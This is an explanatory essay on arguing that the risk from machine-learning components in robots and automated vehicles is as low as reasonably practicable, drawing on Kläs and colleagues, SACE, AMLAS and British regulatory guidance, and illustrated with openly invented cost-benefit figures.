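Suppose the owner of the industrial press can choose between a light curtain and a camera with a learned hand detector, which stops the press when it recognises a hand in the opening. Nobody has a usable estimate of how often the camera misses a hand. But engineers agree that the curtain is less likely to miss one, because it only has to register a broken beam, while the camera has to recognise hands in gloves, in poor light or covered in oil.

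Let *N* be the number of times a year that somebody's hand is in the way, *h* the average harm when the safeguard misses it, and *p* and *q* the probabilities of a miss for the camera and the curtain. The yearly benefit of choosing the curtain is

*B* = *N* × *h* × (*p* − *q*)

The engineers know that *p* is larger than *q*, so *B* is positive, but they do not know how large it is.

If the curtain costs no more than the camera, the owner must choose it, and nobody needs to estimate *p*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this kind of argument a marginal safety claim, used when developers cannot quantify absolute safety but can infer relative safety. If the curtain costs more, knowing that it is safer does not settle the choice. The owner may refuse it only if the extra cost is more than *D* times *B*, and *B* is unknown whether the claim is about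 risk or safety. ONRSR recommends assuming that a control should be adopted unless there is a compelling case against it, so the owner would have to buy the curtain or explain why not.

An ALARP claim, like an ASARP claim, can be made about an unknown risk. Kelly's pattern is hard to follow in that case, because an engineer needs some idea of the risk to put the hazard in a risk class. But HSE settles most ALARP questions by good practice, without arithmetic, and ONRSR accepts qualitative judgements of likelihood. The engineer Miller argues that unscientific predictive methods have developed almost unchallenged in Britain, partly because major accidents are rare and have produced little legal precedent. If he is right, owners should be wary of confident estimates of *p*, which is a reason to use fewer predictions in an ALARP argument rather than to abandon ALARP.

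The ranking also doesn't remove the need to know something about the size of the risk. Even if the curtain is the safest option available, the press could still be too dangerous to run. Comparing the press with a conventional machine may not show whether its risk is acceptable either, because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from its conventional equivalent.

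The verdicts do differ if the ALARP claim covers only the learned component. *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues) proposes a claim that the risk from an AI component's failures is ALARP because of the safety measures applied during its lifecycle, and pairs it with a claim that the component meets a numerical target. The camera's developers might well be able to support the ALARP claim, because they collected all the images and ran all the tests that were reasonably practicable. The press would still not be ASARP if a light curtain at the same price were safer. But the owner's legal duty concerns the people at the press, so an ALARP claim about the press would fail as well.

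### Whether the two claims are equivalent

If a safer system is one with less expected harm, ASARP is ALARP applied to the system's total risk. Menon and colleagues already define ALARP by comparing whole designs, and they treat ALARP risks as the result of reducing *system* risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The British duty is also worded in terms of safety, and specialists call compliance with it ALARP. ALARP arguments can also count a component's benefits. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) includes the downstream benefits of a complex model in its measure of risk, so that engineers can compare the model with other approaches.

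This view seems right because, given the same designs, estimates and disproportion factor, ASARP always leads to the same conclusion as ALARP applied to the whole system. It differs from ALARP applied to one hazard or one component at a time, and in those cases the narrower argument is usually the flawed one. An engineer can correct the flaw without the new term by stating that the ALARP claim covers the whole system and counting every effect of each option, which would probably be clearer to a British regulator.

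The word "safe" also carries a risk of its own, since a reader may take "as safe as reasonably practicable" to mean that the system is safe enough to use. A project that prefers the term could guard against this by making ASARP one part of a larger argument:

- The system is acceptably safe in its operating domain.
  - Nobody's total risk from the system exceeds the upper tolerability limit.
  - The system is ASARP.
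    - The duty holder has searched for safer designs, including designs without the learned component.
    - For every safer design it rejected, the extra cost was grossly disproportionate to the net gain in safety.

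## Arguing ALARP for a machine-learning component

The developers of a learned component may do everything reasonably practicable to reduce its failures and still end up with a component too unreliable to use. Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE therefore proposed in 2021 that developers pair the ALARP claim with a second claim, that the component's failure rate is below a fixed limit.

Kläs and colleagues were dissatisfied with existing argument patterns for machine learning. Some patterns divide the system's safety requirements into smaller requirements on the component. Others go through the known weaknesses of neural networks and argue that the developers have dealt with each one. In both cases, it is hard to show that the list of requirements or weaknesses is complete, and hard to get from a low-level measurement to a conclusion about safety. For example, testers can report neuron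 coverage, which is roughly the share of a network's internal units that their tests have activated, but nobody knows how much coverage would be enough for a given use. Kläs and colleagues suspect that both problems arise because the patterns either lack an explicit risk acceptance criterion (the rule for deciding when a risk is small enough) or mix several criteria.

### Two claims under "sufficiently safe"

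Slightly reworded, the structure is:

- The component is sufficiently safe.
  - The safety risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
    - Support comes from the safety measures applied during specification, construction, analysis and operation.
  - The component satisfies a quantitative safety target.
    - Support comes from specification, testing and operation.

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a mobile robot that carries goods around an industrial site. Factories already use driverless vehicles whose safety systems do not rely on machine learning, but those vehicles can interpret little of their surroundings. A human forklift driver adjusts speed and distance according to where people are walking, whether they make eye contact and whether they wave the truck through. To work as flexibly, the robot needs a component that recognises when a person has noticed it and is giving way.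 The dangerous failure is a false positive, in which the component detects a give-way signal that nobody made and the robot drives on. The target is therefore for false positives to occur in at most a fraction *u* of the cases where nobody has given way.

An ALARP claim alone is not enough because the best available technology may be too poor for the job. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that might get 1 stop sign in 200 wrong. That figure comes from 2019 benchmark results and is outdated, but the reasoning does not depend on it. A car that passed ten stop signs a day (an invented figure) would misread one about every three weeks. Even if its developers had no reasonably practicable way to do better, the car would be unfit for the road. The argument therefore also needs a target that limits the component's failure rate. This target plays much the same part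 as HSE's upper tolerability limit, which applies to a person's yearly risk.

A target has the opposite weakness, because developers have no further reason to improve the component once it meets the target. Kläs and colleagues point out that machine learning is changing quickly, so a fixed list of safety measures would soon be out of date, whereas an ALARP claim obliges developers to use safer methods as they become available. If the robot met its target this year and a new training method next year could halve its false reports at almost no cost, ALARP would require the developers to adopt the method, but the target would not. Kläs and colleagues apply ALARP only to risks between the two tolerability limits, which is narrower than the British duty.

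### Where the target comes from

Kläs and colleagues discuss three criteria from which developers could derive a target. The first, minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a technical system not add significantly to the risks people already face, so that it raises the overall death rate only minimally. They report that most existing products follow functional safety standards based on this idea. This criterion permits only very low failure rates, which a learned component may be unable to achieve.

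Another criterion is that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing systems. Engineers often call this GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*. It applies only if a comparable system exists. Kläs and colleagues think it will rarely apply, because developers mostly use machine learning for functions that no earlier technology could perform. For instance, no conventional device recognises a person giving way.

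A positive risk balance compares the new system with the existing arrangement, including its human operators. The international technical report ISO/TR 4804 applies this criterion to automated vehicles, which are expected to crash less on average than human drivers. Since people make mistakes, this target is usually easier to reach than one based on minimum endogenous mortality. Kläs and colleagues apply the criterion to a robot, which should be at least as safe as a forklift driver.

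They assume that somebody has already turned the criterion into a value of *u*, reasoning that this step depends on the function and has little to do with machine learning. To take an example with invented figures, suppose a warehouse looks at its forklift accidents and decides to accept one collision from a misread gesture every 100 years. Each year its robot has 50,000 encounters with people who have not given way. One false report in 100 ends in a collision, because people usually step back in time. The component may then make one false report a year, so *u* is 1 in 50,000. If the warehouse buys a second robot and keeps the same limit for the whole site, *u* falls to 1 in 100,000. It also falls if people come to trust the robot and stop stepping back. In either case, an unchanged component may no longer meet its target.

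Britain is now choosing a standard of this kind for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport will use to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October the department still had to analyse the responses, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by the trade association techUK. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

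The draft sets no numerical target. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in the Department for Transport's public workshops had suggested one, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that developers would need very large amounts of evidence to show that they had met such a target, and that early deployments in Britain will be too small to provide it. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision statistics also arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

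The department relies instead on ten principles about driving behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. It considers that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This seems plausible for ordinary driving, where an examiner can watch what the vehicle does. It is less convincing for rare failures of perception, because a vehicle could drive impeccably during its assessment and still miss one pedestrian in every hundred thousand. A developer using the two-claim structure could put the British standard under the target claim, but would still need a value of *u* for the pedestrian detector. The ALARP claim would need a separate argument. One of the draft principles is that vehicles should seek to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, but the draft contains no test of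 whether a further safety measure is worth its cost.

### The five phases of development

Both claims rest on evidence from the component's life cycle, which Kläs and colleagues divide into five phases. The examples in the table add some details about the robot's development.

| Phase | ALARP claim | Target claim | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Define what counts as giving way, the operating domain and *u* |
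| Construction | Yes | No | Train the component on recordings of people who do and do not give way |
| Analysis | Yes | No | Find out which gestures it misreads, and use the findings to retrain it |
| Testing | No | Yes | Count false reports on recordings it has never met |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | Watch for bad lighting and changed conditions, and collect new failures |

Specification supports both claims because it guides all the later work and sets the target and the conditions in which the component must meet it. During construction and analysis, the engineers repeatedly train the component and examine its mistakes, largely by trial and error. They may measure its failure rate many times, but they use each measurement to adjust the component, so it can come to suit the particular recordings used for those measurements. A good result on those recordings therefore does not show that the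 component has met the target.

Testing needs fresh recordings that represent the operating domain. Because these are only a sample, the claim also needs a stated level of confidence. Kläs and colleagues suggest, for example, that the probability of wrongly confirming the target should be below 0.0001. A later section covers how much testing this requires. Kläs and colleagues also keep the data for training, analysis and testing in three separate streams, rather than having a "data" phase, because each stream has to meet different standards. Test recordings, for instance, must be representative, which matters less for training recordings.

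During operation, the developers collect information for improving the component. They also detect situations in which its output is uncertain, such as lighting that makes false reports more likely, so that the rest of the robot can respond. They have to notice if the site no longer resembles the operating domain, because the test results would no longer apply.

Kläs and colleagues hold that testing contributes nothing to the ALARP claim, since its purpose is to confirm that the target is met, not to improve the component. This seems too strict. To show that a rejected measure would have cost grossly more than it was worth, the developers need to know how much harm it would have prevented. That depends on the failure rate, and the test result is their best estimate of it. Testing may also reveal a measure they overlooked. If most of the false reports involve people in thick gloves, the developers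 can hardly claim ALARP while ignoring such an obvious improvement. They would have to retrain the component and test it again on new recordings, but the extra cost may well be reasonable.

The five phases are also meant to make the argument complete, because developers who go through them in order can show that they have considered every stage of the component's life. They may still have missed a measure within a stage, so the phases do not make it much easier to support premise 4 of the ALARP argument, that the duty holder considered every option. A measure outside the component, such as a separate walkway for people, does not obviously belong to any phase.

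### The cost curve and the rule for stopping

Kläs and colleagues draw a curve of the component's failure rate against the money or effort spent on it. The rate falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly. Under the ALARP claim, the developers may stop spending when a further pound would reduce the failure rate by less than a minimum amount, *α*. Under the target claim, they may stop only when they can show with the required confidence that the rate is below *u*. This requires more spending than bringing the rate down to *u*, because they also need evidence to rule out a lucky test result. The developers must satisfy both claims, so they must spend enough to meet the more expensive one.

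In the drawing, the target is the more expensive claim to meet. Kläs and colleagues find it an interesting question whether anyone should pursue a component that costs more than is reasonably practicable, but not directly a safety question. The developers can abandon the project, but they cannot use the cost to justify installing a component that misses its target.

According to Kläs and colleagues, *α* may vary with the state of technology and with the business case. British law allows the first but largely excludes the second, since a firm's finances do not affect what is reasonably practicable. Under the British test *α* follows from the disproportion factor. Let *N* be the number of times a year that the robot meets somebody who has not given way, *h* the average harm from a false report, *T* the years of service and *D* the disproportion factor. Reducing the failure rate by an amount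 *r* has a benefit of *N* × *h* × *T* × *r*, and the developers may refuse to pay for it only if the cost is more than *D* times that. So

*α* = 1 / (*D* × *N* × *h* × *T*)

This formula is difficult to use during training because nobody can say in advance how much each piece of work will reduce the failure rate. Kläs and colleagues also do not think it reasonable to set fixed requirements for construction, such as a particular type of model or a minimum number of passes through the training data. They propose that developers monitor what each measure achieves and stop when the improvement reaches "a reasonable saturation". For example, engineers often search at random for better hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They should continue as long as the search produces reasonable improvements.

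The rule has the practical advantage that developers record the results as they go and do not have to reconstruct their reasons afterwards. But diminishing returns do not by themselves show gross disproportion, as some invented figures for the robot illustrate. Each round of training costs £5,000. The robot will be in service for ten years and meets 50,000 people a year who have not given way. An average collision does £20,000 of harm, and 1 false report in 100 leads to a collision, so a false report does £200 of harm on average.

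| Round | False reports per 100,000 cases | Benefit for one robot | Cost / benefit, one robot | Cost / benefit, twenty robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 → 50 | £50,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 50 → 40 | £10,000 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 40 → 37 | £3,000 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 37 → 36 | £1,000 | 5 | 0.25 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the rule of thumb for workers, the developers have to do round 3, because its ratio is only 1.7. An engineer who looked only at the false reports might well stop too early, after round 2, when the curve flattens. If the developers are building one robot, they may refuse round 4, which has a ratio of 5, though HSE would not find that ratio compelling if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. If the same component goes into twenty robots, the training costs no more but prevents twenty times as much harm, so round 4 is clearly worth doing. The curve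 is the same in both cases because it does not include the number of people exposed.

The rule can also lead developers to spend too much. Suppose the robot is so light and slow that a false report causes only £1 of harm on average. Round 1 still halves the false reports, so performance has clearly not saturated. But the round costs £5,000 and prevents only £250 of harm, so the developers could refuse it.

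Another difficulty is that a flat curve shows only that one kind of work has stopped helping. Tuning hyperparameters may no longer reduce errors while the training data still contain nobody in a high-visibility jacket, and adding such recordings could make the curve fall steeply again. The developers also have to choose what to monitor. Overall accuracy combines false reports, which can injure someone, with missed gestures, which mostly waste time, so it could level off while the dangerous errors were still becoming rarer.

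Kläs and colleagues could reply that they meant developers to weigh costs as well as look for saturation. They write of monitoring measures on a cost-benefit basis, and "reasonable" could mean that developers stop when the slope of the curve reaches *α*. On that reading the rule is sound for the measures the developers tried, but it depends on the value of *α*, which they have to justify. The record of improvements is still useful because it provides a measured reduction in the failure rate for the calculation, which might otherwise have to be guessed.

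### The authors' own objections and replies

Kläs and colleagues expect critics to attack both claims. Critics could challenge the ALARP claim because nobody yet knows enough about how well safety measures for machine learning work, or which combinations work best. They could challenge the target claim because there is too little practical experience and empirical evidence to support a target based on a positive risk balance or on minimum endogenous mortality. Kläs and colleagues respond to both objections by proposing to collect data during operation and monitor the market, so that the argument becomes stronger and safety standards can eventually incorporate the results. They accept that existing methods need adapting to machine learning.

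This is a sensible programme, but it does not answer either objection when somebody has to decide whether to switch the robot on. The people who share the warehouse with the first robots bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The reply is also weaker for ALARP than for the target, because operating records show how often the installed component fails, but not how often it would have failed with a measure the developers rejected, unless some robots have the measure and others do not.

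Conventional software has a similar weakness. Its developers often choose safety measures because a standard recommends them, and Kläs and colleagues doubt whether this always follows ALARP. They think their structure would help there too, because developers would have to claim explicitly that their measures are effective and find evidence for it.

Kläs and colleagues also expect the structure to make certification harder, as it would for any complex system certified through a structured argument. Reviewing an argument takes more expertise than going through a checklist. The certification body also could not claim, as it can with a checklist, that it was responsible only for checking compliance and not for whether the system was safe. Experts could reduce the work by developing a full argument for one type of product and then deriving a checklist from it. That might suit a mature technology,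 but Kläs and colleagues themselves object that checklists of measures for machine learning soon go out of date.

### Where other templates put the judgement

Other templates for learning systems also depend on a judgement about how much risk reduction is enough, but they put it in different places. Bloomfield and colleagues, of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote theirs in 2021 for autonomous systems in British defence. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. By this they mean that it meets all its safety requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign it off, which typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Three claims support the top one:

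- The requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour.
- The system meets them when it enters service.
- It will continue to meet them in the future.

ALARP is thus part of the definition of "acceptably safe", and none of the three supporting claims is specifically about it. It matters mainly to the claim about requirements, because a valid set of requirements must be sufficient to reduce the system's risk to an acceptable level. For the robot, the user would have to explain why a limit of 1 false report in 50,000 is acceptable, and why requiring 1 in 100,000 would have been grossly disproportionate. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating the acceptable threshold as clearly as possible and justifying any shortfall. They warn that this takes expertise in both risk management and machine learning, because someone must translate statistical confidence into risk criteria.

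Their templates do include a tool that suits ALARP well. Users are asked to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to show them in the argument along with the answers. A reviewer of the robot might add the objection that nobody had considered a lower speed limit. The developers would then have to assess that option or explain why it was not worth assessing. This gives outsiders a regular way to raise options the developers missed.

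SACE, the York guidance that Hawkins and colleagues updated to version 1.1 in July 2026, leaves each project to define "sufficiently safe". Developers then use its argument pattern to argue first that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and second that it remains so outside that context, for instance if somebody takes the robot into a wet yard. Inside the context, they have to mitigate every hazardous scenario "sufficiently", which also depends on the project's definition. The guidance does not cover legal and ethical questions.

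The top of the pattern has a place for the definition of "sufficiently safe", and the user has to write a separate argument that the definition is acceptable. Someone who defined it as "no worse than a forklift driver" could complete the rest of the pattern without asking whether the robot could reasonably be safer, a question they would have to address if they used Kläs and colleagues' two claims. The definition therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the evidence, though a reviewer might easily take it for a formality.

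SACE covers whole systems, and a companion method, AMLAS, covers their learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS's six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to installing the component. The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment. This claim comes with an explicit assumption that the system's safety process identified those requirements correctly.

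Paterson and colleagues show where such requirements might come from, using a stop-sign detector. They start with how many signs a vehicle could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful and competent human driver. They then account for how many signs it will pass, how many camera frames will show each one, and how far away the vehicle must start braking. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on the planned path. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames and place real ones within 1.2 metres of their true position.

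These limits make sense only for a particular vehicle. At ten frames a second (an invented figure), a detector just inside the 1% limit would report about six signs a minute that aren't there, so the rest of the vehicle has to disregard signs that appear only briefly. A detector that misses a sign in 5% of frames may still be safe, because the vehicle gets many chances to notice each sign. These repeated chances also weaken the stop-sign example that Kläs and colleagues use, since misreading 1 image in 200 is not the same as misreading 1 sign in 200. It is uncertain by how much, because errors in successive frames tend to occur together. For example, a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next.

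The developers then translate the three requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false signs and position errors into one score, and require at least 0.90. The detector must also reach this score across a range of rain, fog, glare and sign damage. A detector can score well overall but do poorly on one type of error, so the developers have to show that any detector scoring 0.90 would satisfy all three original requirements.

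If they succeed, they have a detailed argument for something close to Kläs and colleagues' target claim, but not yet one for ALARP. A detector that finds the sign in 95% of frames satisfies a 95% requirement even if another week of training would raise the figure to 97%. They therefore have to justify the 95% at the level of the vehicle, by showing that a stricter requirement would have been grossly disproportionate, or add an ALARP claim about the component. The first option is often better because the vehicle's engineers can compare a better detector with a lower speed or a second sensor, which the detector's developers usually cannot do.

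## Which safety measures are reasonably practicable for a machine-learning component

Before developers can claim that a learned component's risk is ALARP, they need to list the other measures they could have taken, including changes to the rest of the system. The table gives seven options for the driverless shuttle's pedestrian detector. Further testing can also be an option, as a later section explains.

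| Option | How it reduces risk | Main costs | Risk it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or better data | Covers conditions in which the detector makes mistakes | Filming, labelling, training | Labelling errors, unrealistic synthetic images |
| Retraining | Gives fewer dangerous errors, perhaps from the same data | Computing, engineers' time, repeat testing | The new version fails where the old one worked |
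| Second independent channel | Catches people the detector misses | Another sensor and its upkeep | More false alarms, more complexity |
| Runtime monitor | Spots bad images or unsafe commands and stops the shuttle | Development, interrupted service | Stops in dangerous places |
| Narrower operating domain | Avoids conditions the detector handles badly | Lost service | Passengers switch to more dangerous transport |
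| Conventional component | Fails in ways that engineers understand | Lost flexibility | Cruder reactions |
| Not deploying | Removes the detector's risks altogether | Lost benefits | Existing dangers continue |

### What each option involves

**Data.** *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the data for the stop-sign detector from the previous section. The vehicle will drive on British roads, but the developers have about 52,000 images from Germany, so they remove signs that Britain does not use. They also have too few images of heavy rain, so they generate synthetic ones and check a random sample. The detector may learn to cope with the synthetic rain but not with real rain. An ALARP argument would also have to include the cost of the obvious alternative, filming British roads on wet days.

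**Retraining.** Engineers have to test a retrained component as well as run the training program again. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study that the nuclear regulator commissioned, warns that any update to the model or its training data means repeating most of the testing. A learned component's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so engineers cannot assume that a new version still handles everything the old one did.

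The cost of retesting can determine whether retraining is reasonably practicable. In the warehouse robot example, round 3 of training cost £5,000 and prevented £3,000 of harm, a ratio of 1.7. If the robot were already in service and each new version needed £15,000 of testing (an invented figure), the ratio would rise to 6.7, well above the factor of 3. The developers could lower it by combining several improvements in one release.

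*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and navigates with a learned image classifier. Anderson and Dennis did not think it feasible to base a safety claim on that classifier. One of their designs adds a second channel, an independent sensor such as ultrasound or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The robot takes evasive action if either the classifier or the sensor detects an obstacle.

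Suppose the classifier misses 1 obstacle in 100 and a lidar misses 1 in 50 (invented figures). If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1 time in 5,000. But if murky water hides 1 obstacle in 1,000 from both, they fail together at least five times as often. The developers therefore have to argue that the failures are independent, and cannot assume it just because the sensors are different.

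**A runtime monitor** is a simpler piece of software that checks the component while it is working. In Hawkins's example, a preprocessing stage can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. This would not help when the detector misses a pedestrian in a good image. In its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) expects many systems to need a rule-based layer that keeps the learned component within safe limits. For the shuttle, that could be a fixed speed limit near crossings, whatever the detector reports. ONR expects duty holders to count spurious activation as a new risk, for example if a dirty lens made the shuttle stop on a railway crossing.

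Narrowing the shuttle's operating domain is one possible safety measure. HSE tells duty holders to consider each location separately when a measure would cost too much across the whole system. An operator that cannot justify a lower speed everywhere may still have to adopt one outside a school. If the operator excludes fog from the domain, the shuttle also needs a safe way to respond when fog forms mid-route.

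A conventional component can take over the safety function without replacing the learned component. In Anderson and Dennis's other design, the classifier still navigates, but whiskers around the robot operate switches that cut power to the propellers on contact. The robot can no longer steer away from the obstacle, but the device is simple enough for engineers to make a strong claim about its reliability. Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could use this design at once, whereas the design with evasive action needed software tools that were not ready. If the whiskers operate too often, however, the parts wear out and staff may start to ignore or disable them.

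One option is not to deploy the component. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if the essence of the business were impossible without it, but expects such cases to be rare. The essence of a shuttle business is presumably to carry passengers, which a human driver can also do, so the operator should include a human driver in the comparison, even if the driver turns out to be more dangerous.

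HSE wants duty holders to compare every option with the same starting point. For a system in service, this is the present situation; for a new one, it is a design already known to be reasonably practicable, such as one that follows good practice. Developers of learned components may have no such design, so a conventional component is often the most useful starting point.

### Why good practice gives little help

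HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) requires recognised good practice to take account of the costs, the benefits and the level of risk control achieved, and to define the circumstances in which it is relevant. A fixed guard on a press easily meets these conditions, but adding synthetic images of rain to a detector's training data does not, because the effect depends on the detector, its existing training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. One team's success is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the measure would prevent in another team's system. Techniques also change quickly, so by the time anyone has measured the effect of one, developers may be using a different kind of model.

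HSE says benchmarks for the use of AI are still developing, and it wants to reach a point where AI risk is no longer novel. It plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI as part of its 2026/27 work. For now, developers can draw on several documents, but none settles what is reasonably practicable.

The most detailed guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define measures in the architecture, the development process or both that are sufficient for the component to meet its safety requirements. Developers must also argue that the combination is effective and look systematically for gaps in their data. These requirements set out what developers must justify, but do not provide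 the missing evidence about how well each measure works. A developer could also meet them without asking whether a stricter safety requirement was reasonably practicable.

The study for ONR found the regulator's safety principles strong but concluded that the supporting guidance would need interpretation for AI. It described standards as a key tool for establishing ALARP arguments but found that they were lagging behind the technology. The worst example it gave of this lag was ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, which excluded sensors based on machine learning and required only about five tests. The study recommended that ONR develop a framework for AI, along with architectural approaches and a data strategy. Because the study is advice to the regulator, a developer could not claim to have followed recognised good practice on the basis of following it.

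The IET guidance lists considerations under ten headings, from hazard analysis to maintenance. It acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI and that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank highest, followed by regulators' own guidance, then documents from standards bodies and professional institutes, and finally unwritten industry practice. ISO/PAS 8800 and the IET guidance belong to the third group, which regulators may choose to recognise. HSE's summary of its work on AI mentions neither. A developer outside the car industry would also have to show that ISO/PAS 8800 was relevant.

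Developers would still be unwise to ignore these documents. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team prepare the data for the final checks. A developer would find it hard to defend omitting such a cheap precaution. An unexplained departure from the documents is thus fairly strong evidence that a risk is not ALARP, although following them is only weak evidence that it is. HSE once took a firmer line in a note for inspectors of major hazards, since withdrawn, which said that operators should adopt any measure that looked reasonable at first sight when uncertainty was large.

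### Which costs count

The sacrifice in the Edwards test covers only the duty holder's own money, time and trouble. The table applies the rules in HSE's cost-benefit checklist to the shuttle.

| Cost the operator might claim | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Filming, labelling, retraining and retesting | Yes |
| A slower service that needs an extra shuttle | Yes, as a continuing loss of production |
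| Fares lost while engineers fit a sensor | Yes, if planned maintenance would not avoid the loss |
| Passengers' wasted time | No, because the operator does not bear it |
| A more expensive sensor than the job needs | Only the price of an adequate one |
| Strain on the operator's budget | No |

The operator must also deduct any savings from the cost of a measure. If a new sensor prevents £2,000 of damage to the shuttle each year, the operator subtracts that saving from the cost of the sensor.

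Lost performance counts as a cost when the duty holder bears the loss. HSE gives the example of a guard that makes a machine less efficient. The UK Ministry of Defence also counts reduced military capability as a cost, which seems consistent with HSE's rule because the Ministry produces capability. Passengers' time is harder to classify. Their delay does not count in itself, but if they stop using a slow shuttle, the operator can count the lost fares as a cost.

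Delaying the launch usually costs less than it seems. HSE distinguishes lost production from deferred production, such as oil that stays in the field while engineers work on the platform. If a shuttle will run for ten years whenever it starts, a six-month delay mostly defers the fares. The operator may count interest on the deferred fares and any extra running costs as costs of the delay, but not the full six months of income.

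The dispute is sharper when waiting also delays a safety benefit. Suppose the shuttle will replace a minibus that does £40,000 more harm a year. Collecting more night-time images would take six months, cost £25,000 and prevent £3,000 of harm a year for ten years (all invented figures). The ratio of cost to benefit is 25,000 / 30,000, or 0.8, so the operator has to collect them. But if the launch has to wait, the minibus does £20,000 more harm than the shuttle would have in those six months. The net benefit falls to £10,000 and the ratio rises to 2.5. If the disproportion factor is 2, the operator may refuse to wait.

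The delay justifies launching without the images, but not leaving them out permanently. If the operator launches now and updates the detector after six months, it loses only £1,500 of the £30,000 benefit. Even with £15,000 of extra testing for the update, the ratio is 1.4, so the operator has to make the update.

It also matters who runs the minibus, because HSE limits the assessment to risks that duty holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, through their own undertaking. An operator replacing its own minibus can reasonably count the harm the minibus does. A developer who argues that driverless vehicles will eventually save lives everywhere has a much weaker case. Anderson and Dennis allow a study of options to argue that a prototype's long-term benefits outweigh its immediate disadvantages. This might be a good reason for a trial, but it is hard to fit into the Edwards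 test, because the people near the prototype bear the risk while others may receive most of the benefit.

### A worked trade-off: the detector's sensitivity

The shuttle's detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the shuttle brakes if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is lowered, the detector misses fewer people, but the shuttle also brakes for more shadows and signposts. These extra sudden stops endanger passengers and can cause rear-end collisions.

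In the invented figures below, a false stop causes £20 of harm on average if passengers may stand and £6 if everyone is seated. Each stop also costs the operator £5 in delay.

| Sensitivity | False stops a year | Harm to pedestrians | Total harm, standing allowed | Total harm, all seated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | £40,000 | £44,000 | £41,200 |
| Medium | 500 | £24,000 | £34,000 | £27,000 |
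| High | 1,000 | £18,000 | £38,000 | £24,000 |

When passengers are standing, the operator has to choose the medium setting over the low one, because medium prevents £10,000 of harm for £1,500 of delay. It should not choose the high setting, which would protect pedestrians but do £4,000 more harm overall.

If everyone is seated, the high setting does the least harm. Suppose a rule against standing costs £6,000 a year in lost capacity. Moving from medium with standing passengers to high with seated passengers prevents £10,000 of harm and costs £8,500, including the extra delay. The ratio of cost to harm prevented is 0.85, so the operator has to ban standing and use the high setting.

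HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* warns against measures that reduce the risk from one hazard but disproportionately increase the risks from others. HSE's guidance on transferred risk gives the example of scaffold fans, which protect the public from falling objects but expose the scaffolders who install them to the risk of falling. The employer has to control the scaffolders' risk too, and should not use the fans if that risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the risk to the public. For the shuttle, "properly controlled" means with passengers seated. Compared with the medium setting, the high setting then adds £3,000 of harm to passengers and prevents £6,000 of harm to pedestrians, so it is worth adopting.

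The operator should subtract passengers' injuries from the benefit before applying the factor. If it made the easy mistake of counting them as a cost instead, moving from medium to high with standing passengers would cost £12,500 (£10,000 in injuries and £2,500 in delay) and prevent £6,000 of harm to pedestrians, a ratio of 2.1. With a factor of 3, the operator would then have to adopt the high setting even though it does more harm overall.

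Moving from medium to high adds 500 false stops and prevents £6,000 of harm to pedestrians, so the harms balance at £12 a stop. If a false stop clearly does more harm than that, the operator should stay at medium and does not need a more precise value.

The same problem arises when developers choose between models. In Hawkins's example, they train many candidates, discard those that fail the safety requirements, and pick one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. To decide which trade-off is best, they have to consider how each kind of error affects the vehicle, which the detector's test scores don't measure.

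### When to reopen the judgement

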